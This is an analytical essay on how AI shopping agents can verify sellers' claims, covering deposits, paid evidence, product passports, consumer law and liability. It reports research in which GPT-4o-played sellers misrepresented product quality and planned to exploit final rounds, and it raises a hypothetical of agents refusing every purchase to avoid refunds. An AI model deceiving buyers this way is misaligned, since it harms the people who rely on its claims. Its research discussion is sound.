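In *The trust gap in AI commerce*, the payments consultant Jones (2026) argues that the industry has worked hard to help sellers verify buying agents but has done very little to help agents verify sellers. He describes a test in which Ask Silver, a British scam-detection service, asked ChatGPT for popular bags from the retailer Russell & Bromley. Several of the sources ChatGPT cited were fraudulent copies of the brand's site. There was no separate official site to compare them with, because the retailer had gone into administration in January 2026 and been absorbed by its new owner, Next.

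Visa's directory of verified merchants comes closest to assuring agents that a seller is legitimate. Agents that use Visa's systems will deal only with shops in the directory. Visa also tests whether a shop's website works with agents, but a well-built fake shop could pass that test. Platforms such as Shopify and Etsy also provide some assurance because they check merchants who join.

A verified shop can still lie about a battery. Verification gives the buyer someone to complain about, and the shop something to lose.

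### Making a false claim expensive

A *staked claim* is backed by a deposit that the seller loses if the claim proves false. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested such claims in a simulated market called TruthMarketTwin. GPT-4o played ten sellers and ten buyers, who traded for ten rounds. Sellers chose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise, and the advertised quality set the price. Buyers learned the true quality only after paying, and could then rate the seller.

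A good product cost $4 to make, sold for $8 and was worth $12 to the buyer. A poor one cost $2, sold for $3 and was worth $4. In one version of the market, sellers could also attach an $8 deposit to a claim of good quality. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim and would receive the deposit if the claim was false.

| What the seller does | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sells a good product as good | $4 | $4 |
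| Sells a poor product as poor | $1 | $1 |
| Sells a poor product as good | $6 | −$4 |
| Tells the same lie with a deposit, and the buyer challenges it | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a share p of these lies, a seller who posts a deposit and lies earns 6 − 8p dollars on average. That is less than the $4 from selling a good product honestly once p is above a quarter. Buyers gain on average from challenging whenever the chance of a lie is above one in eight.

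The one-quarter threshold is calculated per item, and it is too low when a seller can make more poor products than good ones. Sellers in the simulation had $18 a round for production, enough for nine poor products or four good ones. Selling nine poor products as good would earn 54 − 72p dollars, where p is the share of lies that buyers challenge. The best honest choice, four good products and a poor one, would earn $17. If deposits don't use up any of the $18, lying stops being more profitable than honesty only when buyers challenge slightly more than half of the lies.

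The table shows the averages over five runs of each version.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Poor products sold as good | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Share of sales that were misrepresented | 13% | 3% |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 | $1,485 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |

Buyers gained mostly because sellers made better products. The payoffs and totals imply that sales of good, honestly described products rose from about 216 to 365 per run. This increase accounts for roughly $594 of the buyers' extra $709, while the fall in lying accounts for only $127.

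The totals also suggest that no seller lost a deposit. An honest sale benefits both sides equally, while an unpunished lie leaves the seller $10 better off than the buyer. Fourteen unpunished lies would put the sellers' total $140 above the buyers', which is the reported gap. Forfeited deposits would have made the gap smaller. So unless the totals exclude forfeited deposits, the remaining liars either staked no deposit or went unchallenged.

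Deposits were optional, and every listed product sold. A seller interested only in profit would therefore have skipped the deposit, lied and kept the full $6, as Lei and colleagues acknowledge. The GPT-4o sellers became more honest anyway. This is decent evidence that the rule improves the behaviour of similar AI sellers, but weak evidence that it would stop a determined fraudster.

Deposits should work much better if buyers insist on them. In the researchers' theoretical version of the market, buyers refuse to pay the higher price unless the seller backs the claim with a deposit. A seller who lies then either finds no buyer or loses money, while honest sellers make the deposit because it costs them nothing. GPT-4o didn't insist on deposits, but a developer could instruct an agent to.

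A deposit also works on a seller's last sale, when reputation no longer matters. In the market with only ratings, every seller the researchers questioned planned to take advantage of the final rounds.

In three stress tests, messages on the sellers' channel described financial pressure, and the protection weakened in one of them. With deposits available, sellers misrepresented no products when the messages were about higher platform fees, an average of 1.0 when they were about debt, and an average of 8.0 when they were about a price war. The last figure is close to the 9.8 in the market with only ratings. Lei and colleagues attribute this to squeezed profit margins. But the platform set all the prices, so the price war existed only in the messages and lying was no more profitable than before. With only five runs and such varied results, the safest conclusion is that talk among sellers can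 affect how honest they are.

*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports about 5,000 rounds of sales in a similar market, where 250 people bought from AI sellers. As Lei and colleagues summarise it, the AI sellers advertised deceptively when ratings were the only check on them. Staked claims reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. The two experiments had similar results, but they aren't fully independent, since Mehta worked on both and they share a design. Both used AI models as sellers, so neither shows how human fraudsters would respond.

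### How large a deposit?

For a real product, the deposit has to satisfy

deposit > extra profit from lying ÷ chance of losing the deposit

Lying about the laptop's battery brings in an extra $200. If half of deceived buyers would notice and claim, the seller must stake more than $400 for the lie to be unprofitable on average. If only one in ten would, the seller must stake more than $2,000, five times the laptop's price. The deposit also has to apply to each sale, because a shop that stakes $2,000 once and then takes $400 from each of a hundred buyers risks very little compared with what it collects.

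An honest seller who borrows at 10% a year pays about $3 to tie up a $400 deposit for a month. Mistaken rulings could cost more, averaging $8 a sale if one honest seller in fifty wrongly lost the deposit. In the simulation, each product's true quality was always known, but a real buyer could swap in an old battery and claim the deposit. To detect this, whoever holds the deposit would need something like the battery's serial number and charge count, recorded at delivery.

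### Paying for facts

Ventirozos and Shardlow (2026), in *Paying to Know*, propose that agents buy facts about a product in small steps. Software can now make payments of less than a cent, so a seller could publish a basic listing free and charge for the details. In their example, an agent looking for a used car under £9,000 pays £0.25 for a summary of a car's service history, £1.50 for a fuller set of records, and small fees to check for theft and unpaid finance. The agent puts about £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car still looks good. For an engine belt costing £15 to £35, it pays a fraction of a penny to confirm that the part fits, £0.03 for a profile of the supplier's reputation, and £0.05 for a certificate of the belt's materials and origin.

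It makes sense to buy cheap evidence before expensive evidence, and these prices are a small fraction of the $43 that a perfect battery check was worth in the earlier example. But the proposal is untested. Ventirozos and Shardlow built no system and collected no data, and their prices are only illustrations. The reliability of the evidence also depends heavily on who supplies it. Paying a seller for a service history does not make it more reliable, but confirmation from a garage or registry would.

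Letting sellers charge for facts also creates problems. When posting a battery reading is free, a seller who doesn't post one probably has a bad battery. This is harder to infer when sellers normally charge, because those with good batteries also withhold their readings until they are paid. A fraudster could also make money from the fees alone. A fake listing for a very cheap laptop that charged 25 cents for its battery reading would collect $2,500 from 10,000 agents, and none of them would lose enough to complain. Payment also shows sellers which buyers are serious. Ventirozos and Shardlow see this as an advantage, but a seller who knows that an agent has already paid for five reports may hold out for a higher price. Agents would avoid most of these problems by buying information from laboratories and registries that earn the same whether the answer is good or bad.

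The European Union is making manufacturers supply some facts free through *digital product passports*, electronic records that a buyer opens by scanning a code on the product. A 2024 regulation on ecodesign created the general system, and later rules will decide which products need a passport. The first passports will be for batteries. The EU's Batteries Regulation, as adopted in 2023, requires them from 18 February 2027 for electric car, e-bike and scooter batteries, and for industrial batteries above two kilowatt-hours.

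Laptop batteries aren't on that list. Even for an e-bike, the regulation restricts the number of charge cycles to people with a "legitimate interest", so a shopping agent may not be able to see it before buying. The passport also comes from an interested party, the company that put the battery on the market, though that company is named and has a legal duty to keep the passport accurate. A dishonest reseller could copy the code from a good battery onto a bad one.

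### What the law adds

The law already makes sellers liable for many false claims. In nearly all of the United States, a seller's statement of fact about goods becomes an *express warranty* if it is part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty" or intend to deceive, so the rule can apply even when a seller's AI agent gets a fact wrong by accident. Businesses that sell to consumers in the EU must also supply goods that match their description.

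A *misrepresentation* is a false statement that persuades someone to enter a contract. The buyer can often cancel the purchase or claim damages, though the amount can differ from damages for breach of warranty. Warranty damages are meant to put the buyer in the position they would be in if the statement had been true. If the principal paid $400 for a laptop that is worth $200 but would have been worth $600 as described, warranty damages would be $400. In English law, misrepresentation damages are meant to put the buyer in the position they would be in if the seller had not made the statement, so they would be $200.

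A buyer claiming misrepresentation must also show that the statement influenced the purchase. An agent's records could make this easy to prove or disprove. If the log shows that the agent disregarded the battery claim and bought on price alone, the seller can argue that the claim did not influence the purchase.

The law mostly doesn't hold sellers to vague praise, which lawyers call *puffery*. Under American warranty law, a seller's opinion or praise alone does not create a warranty, and EU law permits exaggeration that isn't meant to be taken literally. In 2000 a US appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was too vague by itself for anyone to rely on.

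A deposit can help make a seller's promise binding, even if the promise looks like puffery. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed, and said it had put £1,000 in a bank to show it was sincere. When a customer fell ill and sued, the company called the advertisement mere puff. The English Court of Appeal held that the promise was binding, partly because of the deposit.

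Few people will sue over a $200 battery, so regulators do much of the enforcement. The US Federal Trade Commission treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. The EU test is whether a misleading practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. It assumes this consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. Neither test requires regulators to show that a particular person lost money.

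The UK's Competition and Markets Authority says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company built the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. A British shop is therefore responsible for a claim like "new battery" even if a chatbot wrote it. These rules cover businesses, but not someone selling their own old laptop.

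### When the audience is software

The American and European tests both depend on how a person would react. In *Custobots and consumer law* (2026), Rachel Malloch and Kim Rust of the law firm Linklaters question whether these tests will still suit a market where agents deal with one another. The CMA holds in its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that consumer law applies whether people or AI make the decisions. In its enforcement so far, the effect on consumers' decisions has mattered more than the technology.

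A plain lie about a battery is an easy case because it would mislead a person too. The harder cases involve wording that affects only software. The law tolerates claims like "unbeatable" because people know to discount them, but that reason doesn't apply if a particular model takes them at face value. A regulator could ask how the average *agent* would react, much as EU law already considers the average member of a group that a seller targets. But an agent's reactions can change with each update, so sellers would struggle to know in advance what would be illegal. Looking at the seller's conduct might be more practical, for instance whether the seller tested different wordings on a model and kept the ones that misled it.

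Agents should not get less protection than people on the grounds that they read everything, including the small print, though sellers may also argue this. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents read a crucial fact on one page and acted against it a few pages later.

### Who bears the loss when an agent is deceived?

If the agent pays $400 to a fake shop, the shop owes the principal the money, but nobody can find the shop. The principal then bears the loss unless a card issuer, marketplace or agent developer covers it.

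The method of payment can determine whether a seller's claim is safe to rely on. In Britain, a credit card company shares the seller's liability for misrepresentation or breach of contract on most purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000. This protection depends on a legal link that can be broken when an intermediary handles the payment. The Express Tribune (2026), in *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks*, reports that six banks, including NatWest and Bank of America, warned in September 2026 that agents might steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. The banks also said that consumers don't know whether they will be protected or whom to turn to. The banks have a commercial interest in how people pay, but the concern is reasonable. Their reported proposals include disclosing when an agent is involved and explaining how agents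 decide, but none of them would require anyone to check sellers' claims.

Signed mandates may make it harder for a deceived principal to recover a payment. Customers can usually recover payments they never authorised, but often have weaker rights if someone tricked them into authorising one. A mandate is good evidence of authorisation, so it protects an honest shop from a customer who denies placing an order, but it would also help a dishonest shop keep money from a customer it deceived.

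Payment companies haven't agreed on who should pay when an agent relies on a false claim. American Express covers erroneous purchases by registered agents, according to Jones, though much depends on whether a purchase counts as "erroneous" when the agent followed its instructions but believed a lie. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, which draws on a survey of 100 finance and risk managers at British online retailers, describes the liability question as unresolved. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, says that some requirements in payment law were written for predictable systems, while an AI agent may act differently each time.

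Developers of buying agents also face some legal risk. Under the CMA guidance, a company whose agent finds deals for customers should give accurate results and disclose important limitations. A developer is therefore in a weaker position if its agent reports a "new battery" as a fact than if it reports that the seller advertises one. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. They cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not money lost on a bad purchase.

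Making developers refund every bad purchase would give them a strong reason to improve their agents' judgement, but it could also make the agents too suspicious. In the market with 845 advertised laptops, a developer could avoid $36,000 in refunds by having its agents refuse every laptop. Its customers would lose $133,000 in good purchases, which the developer would not have to cover.

### Small sellers and claims that nobody can check

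Expecting sellers to support their claims can favour large ones. A $1,000 certification adds 10 cents to the cost of each laptop for a workshop that sells 10,000, and $20 for one that sells 50. Ventirozos and Shardlow warn that a market in verified data could entrench companies that can afford to back up what they say. Merchants also worry about the cost of new intermediaries, according to NatWest's *Agentic payments trust will define the future*. A closed list such as Visa's could do more harm than a fee, because a shop that isn't on it can't sell to agents that rely on it.

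This is a good objection to fixed costs and closed lists, but a weaker one to deposits and escrow. Sellers pay for deposits and escrow on each sale, so a newcomer pays about as much per laptop as a chain does, apart from higher interest on borrowed money. Deposits and escrow also help sellers who have no record. In the earlier example, an agent should risk $400 at a new shop to save $20 only after 19 of the shop's claims had been checked and all were true. With a $5 escrow service, an agent that expects two thirds of newcomers to be honest can buy from one straight away. Without such safeguards, agents would probably rely more on brand names and review counts, which favour large sellers even more.

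Agents can also keep the burden down by accepting any adequate form of support and asking for it only when the answer could change what they do.

The claim about the workshop's wages is much harder to support. Suppose a false claim of fair wages adds $10 to the price of a laptop and auditors catch 2% of the workshops that lie. The penalty would have to exceed $500 a laptop to make lying unprofitable. A fine of 10% of turnover comes to $40 on a $400 laptop, so it would deter the lie only if auditors caught more than a quarter of the liars. Ginny Fahs of the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports wants agents to reflect values such as ethical labour (Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*), but claims about labour are among the hardest for an agent to confirm. An agent that finds no audit should disregard the wage claim and tell its principal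 that nobody has confirmed it.

Dishonest sellers may also switch to lying about whatever agents don't check. If every agent asks for proof of a new battery, a seller can include a new battery and lie about the fan. This is harder to do when a deposit covers the whole description or when agents vary what they check.
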